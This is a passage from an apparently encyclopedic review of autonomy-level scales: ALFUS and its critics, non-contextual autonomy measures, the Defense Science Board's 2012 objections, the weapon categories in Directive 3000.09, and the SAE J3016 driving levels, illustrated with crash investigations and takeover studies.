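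Another open question was whether levels should compare all machines or only similar ones. Huang and colleagues asked whether an ant and a robot, both working without human help, have the same level of autonomy. They also compared a large ground vehicle that can cross a wide ditch with a small one that can cross a narrow bridge. On a universal scale, somebody has to decide which ability is worth more. These examples seemed to them to favour ratings within a class or context, and they wrote that comparisons between programs "might or might not be feasible". This was a large concession, because agencies had started the group to get a common measure.

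Many metrics had no usable scale. The group proposed rating an operator's workload as low, medium or high but couldn't define these levels. It wondered whether to count screens, mouse clicks or the time an operator could safely look away. It also listed types of soil, but noted that clay may be easy to cross until heavy rain makes it nearly impassable for a light vehicle. It had no formulas for turning such factors into a score.

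Rating a whole system was even harder, because a robot may have many missions. Averaging over all of them would require breaking down every mission in every environment, which Huang and colleagues expected to take enormous effort. Participants at the 2004 workshop also asked whether every robot in a level 10 team is itself at level 10, and whether a team becomes less autonomous if one of its robots gives instructions to people.

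Quality of performance had no axis of its own. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, an interim report on the first workshop by Huang, Messina and Albus, had listed quality among the factors a definition of levels must take into account. Four years later the group was discussing a "hidden" fourth axis. Until then, performance could count only through the mission's goals. If the goal is to find 90 percent of the mines in a field, a robot that finds half of them can't perform the mission. If the goal is just to search the field, that robot may get the same three scores as one that finds nearly all of them.

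### Later criticism

RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page, lists reasons why ALFUS is hard to apply. Evaluators have no agreed way to break down tasks, they can't test every mission and subtask, and one subtask can affect several metrics. Without standard scoring scales, results depend on the evaluator, which matters when competing companies rate their own robots. The method also doesn't provide a way to combine the metrics into a final level.

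The group had identified most of these problems itself. In October 2004 the Future Combat Systems contractors had asked for standard task breakdowns and specific guidance on weights and scores. NIST offered a method it had developed for robot control systems, which breaks a mission into tasks for a group of vehicles, then for each vehicle, its subsystems and finally its motors. But Huang and colleagues noted that the breakdown depends on how the system is built, so two robots may need different breakdowns for the same mission.

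The invented scout's score can change with how an evaluator divides its work into tasks. Suppose its score of 3 for human independence is the average of two tasks, a 5 for driving along the track and a 1 for inspecting suspicious objects. Another evaluator splits the driving into following the track, crossing streams and getting around fallen trees, scores each a 5, and keeps the inspection at 1. The average is now (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 4, although the scout and its operator do exactly what they did before. Weighting the tasks could correct this, but only if the evaluators agreed on the weights too.

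### Testing the robot without the mission

One reply was to remove the mission and the environment from the rating. *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2011) proposed the Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential (NCAP) for ground robots. An evaluator tests the components in each part of the robot's architecture, or how its hardware and software divide the work. The results give the robot an autonomy level, from fully non-autonomous to fully autonomous, and a single number for how well it can perform at that level. *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2013) extended the method to unmanned systems in general.

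This removes the need to break down missions or test each one, and it predicts what a robot could do before it is deployed. An ALFUS evaluation can also be done before deployment, since the framework is meant for writing specifications, but it still requires a mission to score.

NCAP also separates autonomy from success. RoboticLab explains that a robot that fails its mission entirely on its own has the same autonomy level as one that succeeds on its own. Antsaklis, by contrast, counts a system as autonomous only for goals it can reach. Durst and colleagues' definition is more practical for an engineer who wants to know whether a failure came from too little autonomy or from poor components, but neither definition alone is enough for a commander to choose which robot to send.

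The method loses the protection that the washing machine example was meant to provide, because no axis measures how demanding the job is. Component test results also depend on the test conditions. A camera that recognizes obstacles in a bright laboratory may miss them at dusk, and its laboratory score won't reflect that.

Researchers continued to study how to combine the components into one score. *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) uses ALFUS as its example of a contextual method and NCAP as its example of a non-contextual one, and builds on NCAP to evaluate seven small drones. It defines a non-contextual score as an overall expectation of how independent a system could be. A buyer choosing one of the seven for a particular job would still need to know how each performs at that job.

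Durst's own group addressed this gap in 2014 with the Mission Performance Potential, the method it used for the target-tracking drone. It estimates the best performance a system could achieve on a given mission at a given level of autonomy. According to RoboticLab, the method assumes that more autonomy doesn't always improve performance and that the same system can do well on one mission and badly on another. Comparing levels can then help users choose between them, for instance by showing that a robot searches a collapsed building better under remote control than alone. But evaluators must again consider the context that NCAP had removed, and must analyse each mission.

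### How far ALFUS spread

ALFUS's definitions were adopted more widely than its scores. According to Huang, by 2008 three terminology standards and guides from ASTM International, covering rescue robots, unmanned aircraft and undersea vehicles, had adopted or cited the definitions to a significant extent. The Pentagon's 2007 safety guide for unmanned systems also drew on the ALFUS definitions. In January 2008 the ALFUS group moved into SAE, the engineering society that later published the levels of driving automation, as a committee on performance measures for unmanned systems.

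Future Combat Systems, the first client, used a simpler ladder. Its contractors defined five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. The levels depend on how the robot and people divide the sensing, planning, deciding and acting. Huang and colleagues rightly considered the ladder consistent with their framework, since it covered the human independence axis. But it left out the other two axes, which distinguished ALFUS from the older scales. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009.

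In 2014 Durst and colleagues wrote that the field had not validated and adopted any one measure of autonomy. ALFUS is now used mainly as a way to think about the problem, and RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* still presents it to students as a "general but useful model". In 2024, *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* noted that designers could specify a level during development but operators still couldn't measure it in the field, where a system might behave more or less autonomously than its designers intended.

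## The Defense Science Board's case against levels, 2012

By 2012 the Pentagon had paid for many studies that, like the drone chart, sorted machines into levels. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had meanwhile set up a task force of retired officers, engineers and academics to find out why the armed forces made so little use of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), advised the Pentagon to stop debating levels and use a different framework. The task force thought that the services neglected proven functions, such as automatic takeoff and landing, and considered levels one of the reasons for poor design.

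### Why the task force rejected levels

The task force argued that levels focus attention on the computer, although a mission's success depends on what the computer and its operators do together. A program manager who treats a list of levels as a roadmap builds the next function on the list. If that function doesn't fit the mission, the military service has to fill the gap with more people, and the system handles unexpected events poorly.

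A vehicle performs many functions at once, and the division of work between person and computer can differ for each, but levels suggest that the vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission. Commanders who see "fully autonomous" at the top of a scale may also come to fear machines that act without limits. The task force answered that people supervise every machine to some degree, and that soldiers are not fully autonomous either.

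The task force blamed popular versions of Sheridan's work for much of this. It said Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for how a person and a computer interact at a given moment, and readers had turned it into a ranking of increasingly difficult machines. That is a fair reading of the 1978 table, which covered a single decision. But the task force named no program that levels had misdirected. Nobody had measured the damage, and the claim rested on the judgment of experienced people who had watched the services spend time and money reconciling definitions.

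### Three views of a system

The task force proposed looking at a design from three sides:

- **Echelon.** Which people share the thinking with computers? The pilot and sensor operator control one vehicle, a team leader plans and replans its mission, and a mission commander and staff manage the wider operation.
- **Mission phase.** How does the division of work change as the mission begins, proceeds and ends, and when something unexpected happens?
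- **Trade-offs.** What does the whole system of people and machines lose when a new function improves one part of it?

In an invented example, a drone much like the Predator watches a road overnight because a convoy will use it at dawn. At three in the morning, a truck stops and two men start digging beside the road. The table lists a level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for each decision or task.

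| Phase | Pilot and sensor operator | Team leader | Commander and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and takeoff | Pilot takes off by hand (1) | Computer offers three routes and the leader picks one (3) | Commander chooses the road unaided (1) |
| Routine watch | Drone follows the route and reports its position (7) | Computer proposes a detour around cloud and waits for approval (5) | Staff sort incoming reports unaided (1) |
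| Men start digging | Pilot steers and sensor operator aims the camera (1) | Computer suggests a second drone to watch the rest of the road (4) | Commander decides unaided whether to delay the convoy (1) |
| Return and landing | Drone flies home (7), then the pilot lands it by hand (1) | Computer selects video clips and lists them (7) | Staff write their report unaided (1) |

The drone would rate level 7 on its routine flying but level 1 on its landing. Neither rating would help a program manager decide what to automate next. Moving the routine flying from level 7 to level 8 would only stop the drone from reporting its position unless asked. By contrast, the task force estimated that automating takeoff and landing could save 30 percent of the Predator's operating costs.

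A rating of the vehicle would reveal just as little about the commander's column. Every entry there is a 1 because the commander's staff has no software to sort reports or plan. The task force found that the services had concentrated autonomy on controlling vehicles and had missed opportunities to use it at higher levels of command.

### What the drone's crew could lose

The task force listed five trade-offs that designers make whether or not they notice. Each could cause trouble on this mission.

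| Trade-off | What could go wrong that night |
|---|---|
| Best results in expected conditions against resilience | The route saves the most fuel in clear weather and leaves no reserve for fog |
| Efficiency against thoroughness | The software keeps to its search pattern after the digging has made the pattern useless |
| Central against distributed control | Two teams send drones to the truck and nobody watches the rest of the road |
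| Local against global view | The camera zooms in on the men and misses another group two kilometres away |
| Short-term against long-term goals | Staying with the men uses up the fuel needed to protect the convoy at dawn |

Predator operations had already shown some of these problems. Predator data led to a 30 percent increase in analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Planners had expected about 20 continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85. Supporting one patrol often took 170 people. Ten years later Penney and colleagues put the figure at roughly 200, so the increase in autonomy had not produced the expected savings in staff. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) begins its list of myths with the beliefs that automation reduces the need for people, the need for training, and errors.

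The obvious way to save staff is to give one pilot several drones. A DARPA program had shown that one operator could control four aircraft, but only while everything went roughly as planned. Supporters compared the operator to an air traffic controller, who safely handles many aircraft. The task force called this a fallacy, because when an aircraft under a controller gets into trouble, its own pilot handles it. The operator of four drones has to take over the one in trouble after paying attention to something else, and so faces the out-of-the-loop problem.

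The framework is much better than a single level at showing where a design is weak, but it cannot rank two designs. The task force presented it as a candidate for others to refine and said designers still needed a formal measure of brittleness, the tendency to fail outside expected conditions. The framework does not rule out levels, and the mission table uses them without difficulty because each number applies to one decision in one phase. The task force's objections apply more strongly to a single number for a vehicle than to a profile like the one Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000.

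### Two senses of autonomy, or three

A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues defended the recommendation in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) and reported that the task force had been unanimous. Their support was not independent, since David Woods, who co-wrote the paper, is listed as a panel member in Murphy and Shields's slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012).

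The seven myths include the beliefs that autonomy is one thing, that levels are a sound basis for roadmaps, and that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. Several of the arguments repeat objections that Johnson, one of the four, raised against the ten levels in 2011. One new argument is that levels make designers think of work as a sequence of steps, when people and machines often act at the same time.

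The most useful part of the article separates two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. These correspond closely to capability and permission. Early Mars rovers could do more than NASA allowed. Because a mistake would have been very expensive, a large team of engineers directed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the opposite, giving a machine more freedom than its ability justifies, over-trust. A single scale can't show either problem, because both are mismatches between capability and permission.

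They also attribute the Predator's growing staff to the law of stretched systems, which Woods and Erik Hollnagel had named. When a new technology makes work easier, people use the gain to do more work, faster. A drone that can stay over a road all night creates demand for drones over every road. This is plausible for the Predator, although the growth in demand also reflected two wars.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, divided autonomy differently. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), he wrote that people use the word for three independent things: the human's control over the machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision it makes. He compared a toaster with a land mine. Both use a simple mechanical switch and work without a person once set, so they match on control and complexity, but they differ enormously in the kind of decision they make.

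Scharre therefore considered "full autonomy" meaningless unless the speaker names a task. Even a car that drives itself leaves the choice of destination to a person. He recommended asking for enough autonomy for the mission, and thought some aircraft, such as the Global Hawk, already had it. His dimensions are good questions to ask about a machine, but they aren't measurements. He acknowledged that people disagree on where "automatic" ends and "automated" or "autonomous" begins, so two raters could describe the complexity of the same drone differently.

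### Categories of control in Directive 3000.09

Before joining a think tank, Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, four months after the task force's report. The directive sorts weapons by a person's role in selecting and engaging targets, and it has no numbered levels.

| Category | Role of the person | Example |
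|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects the target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon engages only those | A missile that homes in on a tank its crew chose |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects and engages targets, and an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | A ship's Phalanx gun shooting at incoming missiles in automatic mode |
| Autonomous | Once activated, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention | The radar-hunting Harpy |

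Supervised weapons are formally a subset of autonomous ones, but the three categories still form an order, from most human control to least, so a critic could call them levels without numbers. They avoid the main problem of the older scales by grading only one function. A weapon's ability to replan its route or diagnose an engine fault doesn't affect its category. A land mine and a sophisticated drone may both select their own targets, which matters more to a military lawyer than the drone's greater complexity.

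The category also affects whether a weapon needs extra approval. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the services field them, in addition to the usual reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are certain supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast for people to handle. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. In a later study quoted by C4ISRNET (2016), the Defense Science Board pointed out that the directive didn't ban any lethal autonomous weapons and only made their approval more rigorous.

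The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to draw. Suppose an operator sees a column of ten tanks and launches a weapon that picks one of them by itself. The weapon is semi-autonomous, because the operator selected the group. If the operator knows only that tanks are probably somewhere in a valley, the same weapon counts as autonomous, because it makes the selection. The category depends on how much the operator knew and how precisely the operator defined the group, neither of which is a property of the weapon.

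### Why levels came back

The task force's advice had some effect. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry by the leader of the Pentagon's research community on autonomy, began with the task force's definition and three views. The Board returned to the subject with a study, *Autonomy*. According to Zenko's *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, the study's assignment was to identify the engineering and policy problems that stood in the way of wider use.

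But the framework didn't give people a short way to tell each other what they wanted. Penney and colleagues, writing for the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, found that pilots couldn't say how much autonomy they needed in drones meant to fly alongside crewed aircraft, and engineers couldn't turn the pilots' wishes into specifications. Heather Penney told reporters that people throughout the field named lack of trust as the main risk, and that Congress and the Air Force had to agree on what they were buying, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

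Her answer, which started from the SAE driving levels, was a scale of five levels: low automation, partial automation, full automation, semi-autonomous and autonomous. Penney and colleagues applied it separately to flying, navigating, carrying out the mission and working with other aircraft. One of their examples is a "missile truck", a drone that carries extra weapons for a pilot in another aircraft.

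| Function | What the pilot needs | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Takeoff to landing without a remote pilot | 3, ideally 5 |
| Navigating | Holding formation without hitting the ground or another aircraft | 3 to 5 |
| Mission | The pilot chooses the weapon, the moment and the target | 1 to 3 |
| Teaming | Sending data directly to the pilot | At least 2 |

This profile avoids giving the vehicle a single level, which the task force had complained about, and it makes clear that the drone needs little autonomy in using weapons. It doesn't show how the levels change during a mission. Higher levels also aren't always harder to reach. Penney and colleagues note that, for navigation, level 4 may be quicker to develop than level 3. They define automation as fixed rules and associate autonomy with machine learning, so moving from level 3 to 4 changes the method as well as the degree of independence.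 Training software on examples may well be quicker than writing a rule for every situation in formation flying. A manager who used the numbers as a roadmap and built level 3 first could waste years, which is the mistake the task force had warned about.

Drone makers had a similar need for a shorthand. Exyn Technologies, which makes drones that fly themselves, kept getting questions about which level its robots had reached. In 2024 its engineers proposed an answer based on the SAE levels. They acknowledged that they were adding to a pile of competing definitions, and asked the rest of the industry to help improve theirs. In the scale that Kumar, Derenick and colleagues, in *The Challenges of Building Truly Robust Robotic Autonomy*, set out, a level 3 drone flies between waypoints and avoids obstacles while a person stands ready to take over. Level 4 has three parts:

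- At 4A the drone senses obstacles and flies around them.
- At 4B it also interprets them, for example by recognizing that an apparent obstacle is only dust.
- At 4C it uses what it finds to change its mission, for example by breaking off a search to bring help to an injured survivor.

Kumar and colleagues wanted the subdivisions to stop companies from claiming a high level after a demonstration in surroundings that suit their sensors. This is a real danger, but the subdivisions don't quite prevent it, because their labels describe environmental complexity, from "moderate" to "severe", while their definitions describe how well the drone reasons. A drone that finds a survivor in a clean, well-lit corridor and changes its plan shows the reasoning required for 4C without having faced a severe environment. Level 5 requires success in any environment, which no finite set of tests could establish.

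### US military practice in 2026

As of October 2026, the US military appears to have no official numbered scale of autonomy in general use. It still groups drones mainly by weight and altitude. For weapons, it uses the categories in Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 without replacing those categories with levels, and that edition appeared to be still in force in 2026. Numbered levels still appear in think-tank proposals, research and company literature, where they are not used to approve weapons.

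The Air Force's new drone wingmen follow another 2012 recommendation, to develop the autonomy software separately from the vehicle. General Atomics and Anduril built the first two prototypes, and the Air Force chose Collins Aerospace and Shield AI to supply the software that carries out missions. This separation makes it possible to install better software in an existing aircraft. Penney and colleagues expected that a person would have to consent to any use of weapons by such drones, which would make them semi-autonomous under the directive. If a software update let the drone choose and attack targets without that consent, the same aircraft would become an autonomous weapon and would need the senior officials' approval unless an exemption applied.

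## The SAE levels of driving automation, 2014 to 2026

Carmakers and their regulators settled on a numbered scale of autonomy, while the US military has no official one. SAE International, the engineering society that had taken in the ALFUS group, published its levels of driving automation in January 2014. Eighteen months earlier, the Defense Science Board's task force had urged the Pentagon to stop debating levels. The SAE levels run from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full driving automation, and are defined in a document that engineers usually call by its number, J3016. They are the most widely known autonomy scale, and several scales that researchers have since proposed for AI copy their form.

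### Rival scales in Germany and the United States

The Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) developed the German forerunner of J3016 because it wanted to know how existing law would treat drivers who let a car do some of their work. Its project group therefore sorted systems by the duties they left to the driver, in five categories from "driver only" to "fully automated". In 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its own five levels, numbered 0 to 4.

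Neither scale had a separate level for a car that could drive itself anywhere. NHTSA's Level 4 covered both such a car and a robot taxi confined to one district, and BASt's top category assumed a limited area of use. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), SAE's task force found that the German categories fitted its own principles, such as consistency with industry practice and usefulness to engineers and lawyers. The task force largely adopted them, changed some names, defined supporting terms and added Level 5. The first edition gave detailed definitions only for the top three levels, according to In Compliance's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*.

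The NHTSA and SAE levels were both in use for more than two years, until the US Department of Transportation told manufacturers on 20 September 2016 to determine each system's level from SAE's definitions. Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that NHTSA would review these ratings and tell a manufacturer if it disagreed. SAE published the second edition of J3016 on 30 September.

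SAE revised J3016 again in 2018 and, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in April 2021. The 2021 revision clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for assisting a vehicle remotely, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The 2021 edition appears to be the latest, though iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* lists ISO's equivalent document as marked for revision.

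### The terms behind the levels

Four terms from the 2021 edition are enough to derive the levels:

- The **dynamic driving task** is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination and the time of departure is not part of it.
- **Monitoring** is sensing and processing information in real time in order to drive. A driver or a system can monitor the road, the vehicle or the automation itself.
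- **Fallback** is the response when a system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Whoever performs the fallback either continues driving or brings the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition.
- The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as motorways, daylight, dry weather or speeds below 60 km/h.

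SAE distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, the ability to notice a signal and respond to it. Its example is a fire alarm, which people can hear without monitoring it. A driver who must monitor has to watch the road constantly, apart from the short glances away that any driver makes. A driver who only has to be receptive can read a book, but must react when an alert sounds or a tyre bursts.

A system must also perform its part of the driving continuously to count as driving automation. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with only that feature is at Level 0. A car with only conventional cruise control is also at Level 0, because the system holds a set speed without reacting to the vehicle in front.

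### Six levels from five questions

A rater can find the level of any feature by asking the following questions in order and stopping at the first "no".

| Question about the feature | Level if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does it continuously steer or control speed? | 0, no driving automation |
| Does it do both at once? | 1, driver assistance |
| Does it also watch for everything on the road and respond? | 2, partial driving automation |
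| Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? | 3, conditional driving automation |
| Does it work wherever a typical driver could drive? | 4, high driving automation |
| "Yes" to all five | 5, full driving automation |

The answer to the third question determines the person's role. Up to Level 2, the person is the driver, even with their hands off the wheel. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is on. At Level 3 the person is a "fallback-ready user" who must be able to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 anyone in the car is a passenger.

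The fifth question is about place and weather, and the other four are about who does what. SAE International acknowledges that these are independent and that J3016 combines them into one scale for simplicity. A description of any feature between Levels 1 and 4 therefore needs its operational design domain as well as its level. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 on closed tracks for decades, but a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in the rain is far harder to build.

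### One car on one trip

An SAE level applies to a feature in use. The car in this invented example has four features, a combination the standard describes as possible.

| Part of the trip | Feature in use | SAE level | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side streets | None | 0 | Drive |
| Country road | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead | 1 | Steer, watch the road and supervise |
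| Motorway in light traffic | Cruise control with lane centring | 2 | Watch the road and step in at once if the system errs |
| Motorway in a jam | Traffic jam feature | 3 | Stay awake and take over on request |
| The jam clears | None, after a request to take over | 0 | Drive |
| Shopping centre car park | Automated valet parking | 4 | Get out and go shopping |

A car that brakes by itself for a cyclist in the side streets is still at Level 0. If the driver falls asleep in the jam, the feature stays at Level 3, because the level describes the role the maker designed for the driver, even if the driver doesn't perform it. When the jam clears, the sleeping driver won't respond to the request to take over, and the car may then stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy, and it doesn't raise the feature to Level 4.

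No single level describes the whole car well. An average over the trip would be meaningless, and the highest level belongs to a feature that works only in a car park. SAE International recommends phrases such as "Level 4 ADS-equipped vehicle", where ADS stands for automated driving system. This is more careful than "Level 4 car", but a salesperson could truthfully use it for the car in the example, even though the owner still has to drive it to the shops.

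The maker assigns a feature's level, and SAE holds that no set of tests can conclusively establish it, because the level expresses what the maker intended. A feature designed for Level 5 therefore keeps its rating if it gets stuck on one road. This makes sense for a scale that describes how the driver and the system divide the work, since one failure doesn't change what the owner's manual requires of the driver. But it also lets a company put a very capable system at Level 2 by keeping the driver responsible. Tesla did this with the software it sells as Full Self-Driving, which can steer through city streets and stop at traffic lights while the driver supervises.

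### Nominal or ordinal

SAE calls its levels nominal rather than ordinal, which in Stevens's terms would make them interchangeable labels. But if Levels 1 and 4 swapped names, the numbers would no longer follow the order of the five questions, in which each "yes" gives the system another duty or removes a restriction. The same document lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among SAE's improvements on the German scale.

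The explanation that follows the word "nominal" is more defensible, because there SAE denies only that a higher level is better, more sophisticated or due to arrive later. The airport shuttle supports this, since it ranks above a motorway feature that is much harder to build. The levels do rank how much of the driving the system takes on, but they are nominal for almost everything else people use them to compare.

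SAE also prohibits fractional levels such as 2.5. A Level 3 feature that can usually stop safely by itself is still Level 3, because the person has to be ready for when it can't.

### Level 2: watching a machine drive

At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes. On a quiet motorway the person may have little to do except watch for events that the system can't recognise, and must respond to them without any warning. Fitts and colleagues distrusted this kind of passive monitoring in 1951, and it can lead to the out-of-the-loop problem.

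Crash investigators have found that some drivers using Level 2 systems stopped watching the road. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, its Level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, or about 1 percent. It blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting him stay disengaged for so long and use the system on a road with crossing traffic, which Tesla hadn't designed it for. SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to prevent their use outside their operational design domain, but doesn't expect this of Level 2 features.

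A Chinese investigation reached a similar conclusion nine years later. In October 2025 a Changan Qiyuan A07 using driving assistance ran into a broken-down lorry on an expressway in Jiangxi province, and a family of three died. The system failed to detect the lorry, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, long enough for a car to travel about 360 metres at 100 km/h. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the official report listed over-reliance and distraction as the main causes.

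In an investigation closed in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. It had enough detail on 109 of them to estimate when an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. Many drivers had time to act and didn't. In 59 of the crashes the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 for at least ten. The agency concluded that Tesla's method of keeping drivers attentive was too weak for a system that did so much. The figures don't show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less frequent, because they include no count of trips that ended safely.

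Most carmakers try to solve this by monitoring the driver. The cheapest method senses small pulls on the steering wheel, which some owners have imitated by hanging a weight on it. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is harder to fool. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. It rated 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. The best and worst of these systems have the same level under J3016, because all of them leave the same duties to the driver.

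The gap between a system's level and the person's job is even wider in test cars. SAE considers it incorrect to call a Level 4 system Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone. Because Uber was developing driverless cars, the system's intended level was high, but its operator had to watch the road like a Level 2 driver.

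### Level 3: taking back control

At Level 3 the person may look away from the road, but must take over when the system reaches its limits and issues a request to intervene. SAE requires the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request and to leave enough time for an appropriate response. It doesn't specify how much time is enough, which has to be determined by experiment.

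Christian Gold and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. At 120 km/h, a car travels 67 metres in the extra two seconds. Drivers with five seconds decided faster, but their manoeuvres were generally worse. Reaction time is therefore a poor measure of takeover quality, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the situation.

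Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested how long drivers take to resume control when there is no hazard ahead. Their 26 participants travelled at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h) in a simulator and took over when the car prompted them. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and took longer if they had been reading. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. Some of the slow drivers probably saw no reason to hurry, but a designer who allows ten seconds based on the average would still leave some people without enough time.

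A meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took back control faster in urgent situations, after practice in an earlier takeover, and when they weren't holding a device or looking at another task. Level 3 encourages behaviour that slows takeovers, because its main attraction is the freedom to use a phone.

Regulators and carmakers have dealt with the risk that drivers won't take over in time partly by limiting where Level 3 works. The first international rules for Level 3 systems, which the United Nations adopted in 2020, covered only motorways at up to 60 km/h. They required the car to begin stopping by itself if the driver didn't respond within ten seconds of being asked to take over. Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked with Google's early self-driving project, pointed out in Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE’s “levels” of robocars may be contributing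 to highway deaths* (2018) that this approach suits traffic jams, because traffic has only just been slow and the car can reasonably stop if nobody takes over. He expected Level 3 to have little lasting importance and wrote that Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, thought nobody should build it.

Honda sold the first Level 3 car in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz followed in 2023, according to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*. Level 3 has remained much rarer than Level 2, which many manufacturers sell.

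### Level 4 services and the people behind them

Kommersant dates Waymo's first driverless taxi service to 2020 and reports that no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026. Driverless taxis work within mapped areas of particular cities, and they depend on remote human assistants. When a taxi reaches roadworks it can't handle, an assistant may look through its cameras and suggest a way around them.

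SAE classifies the taxi by what its remote assistant does. If the assistant only gives advice and the taxi handles the driving and any fallback, the feature is at Level 4. If the taxi sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback, it is at Level 3. A passenger couldn't tell the difference. In August 2026 AVSC, a vehicle safety consortium that belongs to an SAE affiliate, published guidance on how to select, train and assess remote assistants (AVSC, 2026). The usual six-row chart of the levels does not include these workers.

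The definition of a safe stop can also be too generous. In March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped suddenly in the streets of Wuhan because of a "system error". The stops trapped passengers and disrupted traffic but caused no reported crashes or injuries, according to ABC Color's *China regulará los vehículos autónomos para garantizar que operen con seguridad* (2026). SAE accepts a stop in the lane as a possible minimal risk condition. If the taxis performed their own fallback, each did what Level 4 requires, even though together they blocked part of the city. If the error disabled the driving system itself, the stops were failure mitigation, which J3016 doesn't cover. In either case, the level describes a single vehicle and doesn't account for the effects of many vehicles failing at the same time.

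### What buyers believe

Ilse Harms and colleagues (2021) found that 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car from a wide range of brands, when not even a Level 3 car was on sale in Europe. Harms also co-wrote *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of J3016 and its critics that cites this figure.

The figure shows that many people are mistaken, but how many may depend on what they understood by "self-driving". SAE avoids the term because some people use it for any system that does part of the driving. Someone who believes that a self-driving car is on sale may mean only one that steers itself on the motorway, and may still intend to watch the road.

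In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 53 percent of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 42 percent of regular users of Tesla's Autopilot and 12 percent of regular users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. All three systems are SAE Level 2, so the level can't explain the difference. The systems vary in how they check that drivers are paying attention and in how their makers advertise them, and their buyers may differ too.

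Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Harms's group that drivers feel less responsible for driving safely when a system's name includes words like "auto" or "automatic" than when it includes words like "assist". They also cite a study that found "pilot" in the names of four out of ten Level 2 systems.

Kim and colleagues also examined the owner's manuals of six Level 2 systems, and none used the SAE levels, though manufacturers use them in advertisements and press releases. People therefore see the level when choosing a car but not when looking up how to use it.

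### A ladder, a plus sign and shared control

Templeton argued in 2018 that numbered levels had misled the industry as well as the public, because a scale from 0 to 4 or 5 suggests that engineers will build each level on the one before. By his account, the first automated vehicle on the market was the Navia, a slow shuttle without a steering wheel that would count as Level 4, and Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot came later and used different technology. Most companies that wanted driverless cars started on them directly and made little use of driver assistance technology.

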